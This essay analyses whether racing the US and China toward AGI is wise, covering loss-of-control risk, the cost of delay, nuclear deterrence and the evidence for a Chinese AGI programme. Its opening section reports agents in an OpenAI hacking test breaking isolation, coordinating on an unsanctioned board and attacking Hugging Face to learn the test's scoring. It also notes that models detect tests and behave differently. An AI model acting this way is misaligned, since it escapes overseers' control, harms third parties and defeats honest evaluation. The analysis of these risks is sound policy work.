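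### The 2026 incidents and the problem of control

Until 2026, most evidence about loss of control came from thought experiments and laboratory tests. That July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

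Rendall and colleagues cite this incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and it is good evidence for that. It is also disturbing evidence about OpenAI's supervision of its agents. The attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI will take over. The agents' task was hacking, so their assignment was already close to what went wrong, and the motive METR describes was narrow and connected with the test. The attack does not show that they had a lasting ambition for power, or that OpenAI could no longer stop them once it knew what they were doing. Pessimists can say that more capable agents would be harder to find and stop, while optimists can say that OpenAI's isolation was poor and that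 engineers know how to improve it. Both would have expected something like this incident, so it does little to settle their disagreement. It should surprise people who thought that current systems stay within their instructions unless a malicious person tells them otherwise.

Testing may not settle the matter either. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, among other work, to show that frontier systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it. And no one can safely test the most important case, in which a system is much more capable than the people supervising it.

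### Is delay worth its cost?

People who agree about all of these dangers may still disagree about whether to slow down. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that AGI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that putting it off for a year means 30 million deaths that AGI would have prevented. Suppose also that the extra year reduces the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. There are about 8 billion people, so the delay would save 80 million lives on average, which is more than it costs. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.375 percentage points:

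30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00375

Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Even if we knew, deciding whether to delay would depend partly on values. Someone who gives weight to all the generations that extinction would prevent will accept a long delay for a tiny reduction in risk. Someone who thinks a government should look after people who are alive now will want a larger reduction, and so may an elderly person hoping for a cure. Others refuse to weigh delay against risk at all, because they think no company or government has the right to take such a risk with everyone's lives without their consent.

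Some advocates of speed argue that delay would not reduce the risk, because it would also hold back safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have each generation of AI for half as long before a more powerful one replaces it. They can therefore do less safety work with its help, and they know less when they reach each level of danger. Many safety methods are also tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. Some protections depend on laws and institutions, and AI may do little to speed up legislatures. This is a good argument against haste but a weaker one against steady progress, because a complete halt would eventually deprive safety researchers of new systems to study.

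### What do researchers and the public want?

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In one question, respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

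The survey also asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same disaster happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second possibility is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents were therefore probably guessing, and readers should not take either figure very literally. Also, only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. The survey is still good evidence that fear of catastrophe is common among people who build AI, and that many of them expect AI to be good anyway.

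In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The question was about AI in general, so respondents may have been thinking of chatbots or lost jobs rather than AGI. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities, when asked, want slower development and do not want AI that is smarter than humans. But answers to such questions depend a lot on the alternative. The same person might respond very differently to "Should companies build AI smarter than people?" and "Should America let China build it first?"

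### Who would get the benefits?

AGI could make the world richer on average and still make many people poorer. According to Aguirre, companies hope to automate human labour and collect a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. Workers would lose most of their bargaining power if AI could do their jobs more cheaply. Whether they shared in the gains would then depend on taxes, ownership and politics rather than on what the AI could do.

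This affects the racing argument because its proponents talk about what "America" would win. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites World Bank figures showing that more than 60% of American workers are exposed to AI, compared with about 40% in China. Exposure means that AI could do or help with some of a worker's tasks, so these people will not all lose their jobs. But if a country's companies built AGI first, its office workers might also be the first affected.

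Fearon argues that if AGI really gave godlike powers, no country would have accountability mechanisms secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. An American has reasons to prefer domination by Washington to domination by Beijing, such as elections and courts. Those reasons are weaker if AGI lets a president rule without citizens' cooperation, but they still count, because the institutions in place when someone gains such power matter a great deal. A system that locked in one country's values forever could also go badly without malice if those values were mistaken.

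### What would it take to dominate a rival?

Even if AGI benefited everyone, a state would have to explain why it needed to have it first. The usual answer is that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says China might fear that American superintelligence would cause the Communist Party to lose power or China to stop being a great power. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two routes to a decisive advantage. One is a wonder weapon that could break through cyber defences, disable an enemy's command systems and overcome everything else the enemy had. The other is much faster science and industry, which would shift the distribution of power through economic growth.

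Both routes require the leader to be far enough ahead, stop the rival from copying its AI, turn the AI into usable power in time, overcome the rival's nuclear weapons, and keep control of the AI throughout.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt advocates' frequent assumption that AI gives a state no power to dominate its rivals below some threshold and complete power above it. A state whose AI is at level 30 may well be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. If improvement is continuous, the distance between the two states matters more than who reaches AGI first.

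A large lead is hard to build when followers can copy. Anyone with access to a model can train a cheaper one on its answers to many questions, a technique called distillation. A spy service could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to have reached the second or third. Graylin notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also writes that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched the hacking abilities of Anthropic's more restricted Mythos model.

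To catch up by stealing a model, though, a thief also needs enough chips to run it and enough expertise to improve it. If the leader's models improve quickly, the stolen weights may be out of date within a month, and the thief would have to steal again.

The leader must then turn better AI into better armed forces. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023), whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, study earlier technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity, and find it unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, which must be manufactured. Fearon's example is a brilliant design for drone swarms, which would still need factories and thousands of small decisions about production, training and tactics.

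Graylin thinks that the American military is particularly slow at this. Certifying a model for use with secret data can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of American operations against Iran in 2026 used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. He concludes that a lead of a few weeks or months could disappear before the armed forces had approved the software. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China and opposes Washington's current strategy, and his essay gives few sources for its figures. But slow procurement is a well-known problem, and people who want to race dislike it as much as he does. However, a government might abandon its usual procedures in an emergency. Cyberweapons also need no factories, so an attack on computers is probably the quickest way to use a lead in AI militarily.

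### Could AGI defeat nuclear weapons?

A state may have the best economy and the best drones in the world and still be unable to conquer a nuclear power. Fearon's example is North Korea. It has 7% of America's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he says, the stronger side usually won wars between great powers. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. AGI would change this only if it let its owner destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of them after launch.

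Fearon argues that to disarm a well-prepared enemy, an attacker must find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons, and destroy them at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to work as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse realistically. AGI might improve every part of the plan and still be unable to estimate reliably whether the whole would work. The defender can also add cheap decoys. If American sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could keep them in Lake Qinghai.

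A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems looks easier, but its effects would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy recovered. States can make such attacks harder by isolating these systems more strictly from other networks and giving commanders printed tables of random codes.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence faces even worse problems. Attackers can use hypersonic missiles that change course at random, or so many decoys that no computer could pick out the real warheads. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance, just as smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors could not stop bombs that were already in place.

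Fearon makes a strong case that AGI would not give the leading state enough confidence to attack. His case is weaker if the change is very fast, because the defender needs time to notice the danger and build countermeasures. As he admits, some of these countermeasures are themselves dangerous, such as great powers hiding nuclear weapons in each other's cities.

Fearon thinks it unproductive to speculate about abilities that nobody can describe. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't unlikely just because it is hard to imagine, since people who had never heard of viruses still died of them. Our speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government little to plan with. And if AGI might have any power, however hard to imagine, it might also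 be able to escape its owner.

Even a mistaken belief that AGI would give a decisive advantage could cause a war. A state that thinks its missiles may soon be useless has a reason to attack while they still work, or at least to prepare to launch them more quickly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that a race driven by expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage would itself be a serious danger to the United States. Rivals might also sabotage the leader's data centres before it could use its lead.

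### Could a few months be enough?

The best reply to much of this scepticism is that an intelligence explosion would change the value of time. Suppose that the leader enters an explosion six months before its rival, and that capability, on some suitable scale, then doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every year, the leader's systems will be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's when the rival's explosion begins:

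2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4

If it doubles every two months, they will be eight times as capable:

2^(6/2) = 8

The rival is six months behind in both cases, but a six-month lead is a much larger advantage in the second. Ding and Dafoe's historical examples may be a poor guide here, because technologies like electricity were not used to develop better versions of themselves every two months.

The reply is stronger on the size of the lead than on what follows from it. If the explosion takes place only in software, the leader may have brilliant weapon designs but the same factories. If AI also speeds up the making of chips, robots and machine tools, the leader's economy and army can pull ahead too, though new factories take time to build and may be visible from space. The leader would have to do something in those six months that its rival could not later reverse. Otherwise the rival would go through its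 own explosion, and the gap would close once the leader's progress slowed.

Greater speed also makes control harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overcome every other source of national strength. This is the most awkward problem for the decisive-advantage argument, because assuming a more powerful AGI makes it easier to believe that it could defeat a nuclear deterrent but harder to believe that officials could supervise it during a hurried six months. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence might itself end up dominant.

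The two things are compatible if AI obeys its makers even when it understands far more than they do. Aschenbrenner hopes that a healthy lead would give researchers time to ensure this. But a state can't use the same six months both to do careful safety work and to win before its rival catches up. It would need a longer lead, or a rival that was also willing to wait.

### Gaining power without domination

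A state could benefit from AGI without dominating anybody. Jacob Stokes, a former White House adviser, examines how this might happen in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in August 2026. He argues that building AGI first would not bring supremacy automatically, because a state has to convert the technology into growth, influence and military strength. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) lists the five channels he identifies:

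- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
- the risk of losing control of AI systems
- wider political consequences

According to Stokes's list, a country could lose power by building AGI first if it suffered a disaster with its own AI or if mass unemployment caused its politics to break down. Through the other channels on the list, a state gains power by using AI well, and that state isn't necessarily the one that invented it. Graylin thinks countries that spread good-enough AI through their factories, hospitals and offices will gain more than the country with the best model.

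Such gains could last a long time. If a country grew two percentage points faster than its rival for 20 years, its economy would become almost 50% larger relative to the rival's. This would be a good reason to invest in AI, train people to use it and protect important technology from theft, but not to treat AGI's arrival as the end of a race or accept a catastrophic risk to reach it a few months earlier.

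The atomic bomb gave the United States a real advantage that did not last. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* says that the bomb gave the country unparalleled influence, but that the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. This doesn't prove that being first was a mistake, since a Soviet monopoly might have been worse. The United States also never tried to use its own monopoly to disarm its rival, so nobody knows whether a more ruthless government could have made the advantage permanent.

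### Good to have, or good to have first?

"AGI would be good" and "we must have it first" can each be true without the other. If AGI were easy to control, discovered cures for most diseases and quickly became cheap everywhere, it would be very good for the world, but a country that got it a year later would lose only a year of the benefits. Similarly, people in most countries benefit from antibiotics that were invented elsewhere.

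AGI could also be bad for the world and still be worth having first. Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb thought it a terrible weapon, but they were more afraid of a world in which only Germany had one. Someone may make the same argument about AGI and China. Amodei's hopes for medicine don't support that argument, which requires evidence that China would otherwise build AGI and that having it first would protect the United States.

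If nobody can control AGI, it would not be beneficial, and being first would not secure any benefit. It would make little difference who built it, and a state that rushed to be first would only make the disaster happen sooner.

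## Is China running an AGI programme?

People who say that China has an AGI programme may mean that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, that state-backed research institutes are, or that national policy names AGI as a goal. They may also mean that the state is running a crash programme, or that the armed forces have a secret project. The public evidence for these claims varies widely, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

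| Claim | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies aim at AGI | Very strong: their leaders say so |
| State-backed institutes aim at AGI | Strong: one has AGI in its name |
| National policy names AGI as a goal | Mixed: much depends on how one translates a single term |
| The state runs a crash programme | Weak, with some evidence against it |
| The armed forces have a secret AGI project | Almost none either way |

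Many countries have AGI projects. In 2020, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 projects, many of them small, in 37 countries. A country could have such a project without its government taking any interest in it.

### Which Chinese companies want to build AGI?

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, collected statements by Chinese AI executives for an imaginary debate about whether China is racing to AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, had said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, spoke of research on superintelligence and wanted to lead the world. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made a commercial case, saying that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AI with most human abilities would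 create the world's largest industry. But Robin Li of Baidu said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

The companies have become more ambitious since then. Semafor reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and that Zhipu would use money from a share listing to fund its own attempt.

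Some Chinese AI developers now talk about AI that improves itself. At a state-backed forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's MiMo models, told officials and investors to expect "self-evolution" to dominate AI development in the coming year, and said that developers could already see a practical way to achieve it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In July, Tang told his employees that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint (2026). He called this the "Touch High Project" and said the company would also invest heavily in safety. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), says Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

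Executives have reasons to exaggerate, since grand aims attract investors and talented staff. A two-year plan that a founder presents to his employees is better evidence than a slogan, but it doesn't show that the company has carried out the plan. A speech about self-evolution is much weaker evidence than METR's measurement of a speed-up at Anthropic, which used internal data.

The companies may also mean something less ambitious by AGI than Aschenbrenner does. According to jacquesthibs, they seem to have begun taking AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Wu is an exception. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, quotes him calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

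None of this shows that the Chinese state wants AGI. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek got all its money in early 2025 from its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Zhipu is closer to the government, because several state-led funds invested in it that March. The government could also pressure any of these companies or take one over. The companies' ambitions therefore matter to an advocate of racing even if the government does not share them yet, because it could build on their work if it changed its mind.

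### State-backed institutes

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) began work in 2020 with support from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its director, Zhu Songchun, had run a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years. According to a profile by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, BIGAI has recruited about 30 top scientists who trained at leading American and British universities. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big task", and he looks to brain research for ways to make AI learn more from fewer examples. BIGAI chose not to build huge language models.

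Zhu told senior state bodies that AGI was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the project that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. This is good evidence of what Zhu wanted from the government, but it doesn't show that the government agreed. Scientists in many countries tell officials that their own field deserves a project on that scale.

The broadest search for Chinese AGI research is a 2023 CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China, and three colleagues wanted to know whether scientists were doing the work that institutes and officials claimed. They listed a dozen research topics that might lead to AGI, including memory, reasoning, robotics, brain-like chips and learning from few examples, then searched Chinese and international databases in Chinese and English for papers from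 2018 to 2022.

The first searches produced about 500 papers. To find more, the researchers picked out the most interesting ones and looked up what else their authors had written. A paper needed three points to qualify. It got two if an expert judged it significant and one each for a good journal, an important funder, many citations and many downloads. After further searches and several rounds of pruning, the researchers had 850 papers with more than 2,000 authors. Chinese scientists were working on every topic on the list, and the researchers concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

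The study establishes that many capable Chinese scientists work on problems relevant to AGI. But only 61 of the 850 papers, about 7%, were about AGI in general. The rest were about what the researchers call precursors, such as robot navigation and emotion recognition, and scientists who study these may have no interest in AGI. The study also gives no comparable count for the United States or Britain, so it cannot show that China's interest is unusual. The researchers excluded thousands of papers on routine applications, and they admit that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection.

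According to the same study, five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70% of the total. This figure is probably too high, because it adds up the institutions' separate totals, which counts a joint paper by Peking University and BIGAI twice. But Beijing is clearly the centre of this research. In 2022 BIGAI began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how such research is applied outside the laboratory. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a general AI platform for the city's industries. The next year Peking University helped to set up an institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that draws on data about individuals,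 groups and public services. Officials could use it to predict the effects of a policy, the spread of a rumour or the movement of crowds. The scientists also hope that AI will become more general by dealing with real surroundings, as children do, and not only with text.

Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project to other cities if it succeeds. They make a good case that state-backed scientists in Wuhan are seeking AGI by a route that Western companies mostly ignore. Their claim that DeepSeek's rise confirms a race and that the national government shares the goal has much less support. Their note for this claim cites DeepSeek's description of itself and their own earlier study, but no government document.

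The computing power is also modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops (400 million billion calculations a second) in September 2024. If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, that equals about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. All the city's centres together were due to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025, which would equal about 30,000 such chips. American companies were by then building single clusters of 100,000. The gap would matter less if Zhu is right that AGI needs little data, but nobody has shown that he is.

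### What does 通用人工智能 mean?

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence". Its first two characters, 通用, mean "general" or "for general use", so the term can also refer to general-purpose AI, which does many jobs instead of one, such as a chatbot that writes poems and computer programs. CSET's researchers use both translations in the same study. A government that promotes 通用人工智能 may therefore want either a machine that can do everything people can or better chatbots.

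The State Council's 2017 plan for AI mentions general AI in a phrase about "mathematical models and theory". CSET says the plan names general AI as a key to dominating the field. Johnson quotes the phrase as evidence that AGI was already a research target, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. The phrase shows that officials were willing to support basic research on general AI, whichever kind they meant, but it is weak evidence that they planned to build AGI.

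In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, since everyone was talking about it. The Skeptic replies that Party newspapers often explain Politburo statements, and that a *People's Daily* article soon explained this one. The article contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI and said it was at an early stage. The Ministry of Industry then included the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025. The Skeptic's argument is stronger, because officials who expected AGI soon would be unlikely to set such a low target.

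The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, revived the argument in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that the plan promotes various kinds of AI and even says to "explore" the development of AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the collection, translates the same passage as exploring "development pathways toward general-purpose AI". She notes that the government's 2026 work report doesn't use the term, and infers that officials see it as a worthwhile longer-term aim. Even in Triolo's translation, "explore" is a cautious verb for a plan that elsewhere uses military metaphors about storming fortified positions.

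However, 通用人工智能 sometimes does mean AGI. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on who is to blame if AI gets out of control, appeared in July 2026 on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. It mentions Elon Musk's fear that humans may lose control of AI once somebody achieves 通用人工智能. The term must mean AGI there, because general-purpose chatbots already exist. In Peng Fei and Zeng Yi's *为何全球关注超级人工智能（连线评论员）* (2026), a conversation in *People's Daily* about superintelligence, Peng contrasts superintelligence with 通用人工智能, which he says people discuss with enthusiasm. Readers of the Party's own media have clearly encountered the idea of AGI, so translators have to judge from context what the term means in each document.

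### Does national policy aim at AGI?

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, makes the fullest case that China is running an AGI programme. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a single strategy with two parts: making breakthroughs in general AI and spreading AI through the economy. The spread of AI, he says, brings growth and public support, which help to sustain frontier research. In his view, Beijing wants both AGI and useful applications, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two it wants.

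His evidence begins with the 2017 plan. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should venture into AI's uncharted territory and achieve "disruptive" breakthroughs. The city of Beijing backed BIGAI in 2020, and in 2023 it published measures calling for "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能. Other regions held competitions and offered subsidies. In April 2025 Shanghai named several branches of general AI that it wanted to develop, and Xi told the Politburo that month to seize the opportunity and gain the advantage in AI. That August the State Council published its AI Plus policy, with targets up to 2035.

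Johnson's best evidence is the local documents, which use the term "AGI". Beijing's measures treat AGI as something new to work towards. He relies much more on inference when reading the national documents. He admits that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and he calls Xi's 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. He also cites a Ministry of Industry meeting that called for both "general large models" and models for particular industries. The contrast suggests that "general" there meant only "not specialised". If policies to spread AI count as part of an AGI strategy, almost any ambitious AI policy would seem to count too.

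The AI Plus policy is mostly about applications. According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), its targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials can measure progress against such targets and may lose promotions if they miss them, whereas under the Five-Year Plan they are only meant to explore AGI. The emphasis was still on applications on 26 November 2026, when People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) celebrated smart vehicles, factory robots and driverless mining trucks.

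Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks this emphasis reflects a different bet on what AI is for. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March 2026, he argues that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese companies compete by trying to get more from less computing power, have more people use AI, and put it into robots and other machines. In April, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

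Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 article for The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are promising but probably inadequate. They also write that the leaders' main aim is economic development, and that the race to AGI is among American companies.

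These sceptics show that AGI is not the main goal of Chinese policy. It is harder to show that AGI isn't a goal at all, since a government can subsidise factory robots this year and hope for AGI later. AI has also become more prominent in China's plans. Writing in DigiChina's collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, up from six in the previous one. He points out that, in their plans, both the American and Chinese governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development, so the contrast between an AGI-obsessed America and a practical China can be exaggerated.

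### What did Chinese leaders say in 2026?

In January Xi called AI an epochal technological transformation but warned provincial governments against treating it as a race to spend the most, according to Telepolis' *Tego się już nie zatrzyma. Chiny mówią, że to epokowy przełom*. In July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he asked how humans should live alongside machines that begin to think. According to Zhong, he called for open innovation, safe and controllable AI, respect for different civilisations, and better global governance. He said AI must always stay under human control. He also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which Mint interprets as aimed at American restrictions on chip exports.

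According to these accounts, neither speech set AGI as a goal. But Xi has also said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. When Amodei and others called for a slower pace that month, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed such calls as "fearmongering". Zhong had similarly written in July that the way to address the risk of losing control was to speed up work on governance, and certainly not to refuse to develop AI.

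The most striking statement is an article about an "intelligence explosion" that *Qiushi* published on 16 November, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. It warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The translation matters here too, since some Chinese readers understand the journal's term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

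*Qiushi* is an important journal, and its editors would not have published such an article unless they thought the subject respectable. But it publishes theory, and a change of policy would normally also appear in plans, budgets and instructions to ministries. In June, *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party theory magazine, had published a very different view of AI. Its *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) includes an essay by Yang Jianlei, who regards AI as a tool of production and says that people do not really want to build another kind of mind. He wants China to avoid the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity.

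Even if the November article reflects the leadership's views, leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion might want to reach one before the Americans, or might fear one enough to accept limits. The article doesn't call for a slowdown, but its warning about AGI doesn't show that China has decided to build it either. Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator had already expressed similar fears in 2025, writing that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources by itself and compete with humanity for control. The following year, neither the Five-Year Plan nor Xi's speeches showed any sign of a national AGI project.

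### Is there a crash programme?

A crash programme would need a central authority with a lot of money and control over scarce chips. ChinaTalk looked for such an authority in early 2025 and did not find one. China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among many smaller data centres that were often partly idle. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have concentrated the chips in large clusters.

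The Believer's best evidence was the Bank of China's announcement in January 2025 of a programme of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to support AI over five years. Its launch brought together the main ministries and technology companies. The Skeptic calculated that this was $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend. The bank's money was also for robotics, new materials, drones and much else, and state banks do not like risky research. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case overall, but warned that things were changing fast and that a radical concentration of resources would signal a new policy.

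Some later developments point in that direction. The Five-Year Plan supports very large computing clusters and a national network to share computing power. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's collection that the network is meant to use existing chips more efficiently. She cites an estimate that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. She says the gap arose because state-owned companies and government agencies have long run their own data centres instead of using large cloud providers, which left scarce chips scattered among many small sites. The network would help a crash programme, but it would also help any country that is short of chips. Similarly, Xi may have warned the provinces because he wants to concentrate resources or simply because he dislikes waste.

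Beijing's response to Anthropic's Mythos model is stronger evidence of state pressure. Mythos can find security flaws in software automatically, and Mint reports that the Chinese government was alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. This shows that Beijing can quickly direct companies towards a particular frontier capability. But a government that feared American hackers would do the same even if it were not pursuing AGI, and the companies still seem to have worked on the problem separately.

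Yang's essay in Hongqi Wengao shows why ideology does not settle the question either. He recommends the "new national system", under which the state concentrates resources on a few key technologies, and he thinks it suits risky, long-term basic research in AI. China therefore has an official doctrine under which it could launch a crash programme. In 2024 Aschenbrenner described what would follow "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", in the section of Situational Awareness titled *the free world must prevail*. Evidence since then suggests that the Party has become much more interested in AI but has not yet organised the country around AGI.

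### Could there be a secret military project?

Public sources reveal little about whether China is running an AGI programme. CSET's researchers warn that their collection of papers might miss the most important work, because states do not usually publish strategic research. Public sources do show some links between civilian research and the armed forces. Wang Feiyue, one of the most prolific authors in the collection, holds senior posts at both the Institute of Automation and the National University of Defense Technology. Wuhan's supercomputing centre serves national defence as well as aerospace and gene sequencing. Such links would make a secret project easier to staff, but they are common in countries with large armed forces.

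The military's open writing is about more ordinary uses of AI. In November 2026 the armed forces' newspaper published Li Shuwu's *军事论坛丨智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, an article on how AI could help turn military theory into practice. Li recommends simulated battles, virtual training grounds and software that tracks new ideas about war, but doesn't propose building AGI. However, the armed forces would not describe a secret AGI project in a newspaper, so the article is evidence only that they take military AI seriously.

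### How far behind is China?

In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated from its benchmark index that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Chinese researchers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* for its report in Mint also said they were behind American laboratories by months or more, even though several Chinese models ranked high globally.

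Most of China's best models are open, so anyone can download and run them. On a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44. This comparison covers only models that outsiders can test. If American companies are keeping better models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies are, the real gap is larger.

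The gap between Chinese and American models may be smaller in some fields. Zhipu claimed in August that it had matched Mythos at finding security flaws, only months after Anthropic revealed that model. If this is true, China has almost caught up in one of the areas that matter most to armed forces. But Zhipu was describing its own product, and a model can match another on a test of known flaws and still do worse against a well-defended network.

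The gap in computing power is much wider. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated discussion from January, Lin Junyang of Alibaba estimates that the United States has roughly 10 to 100 times as much. Yao Shunyu of Tencent says the main obstacles are software and chip production capacity, especially the lithography machines that print the circuits. He adds that Chinese teams are very good at reproducing a method once someone has proved it works, but less willing to try something that might fail.

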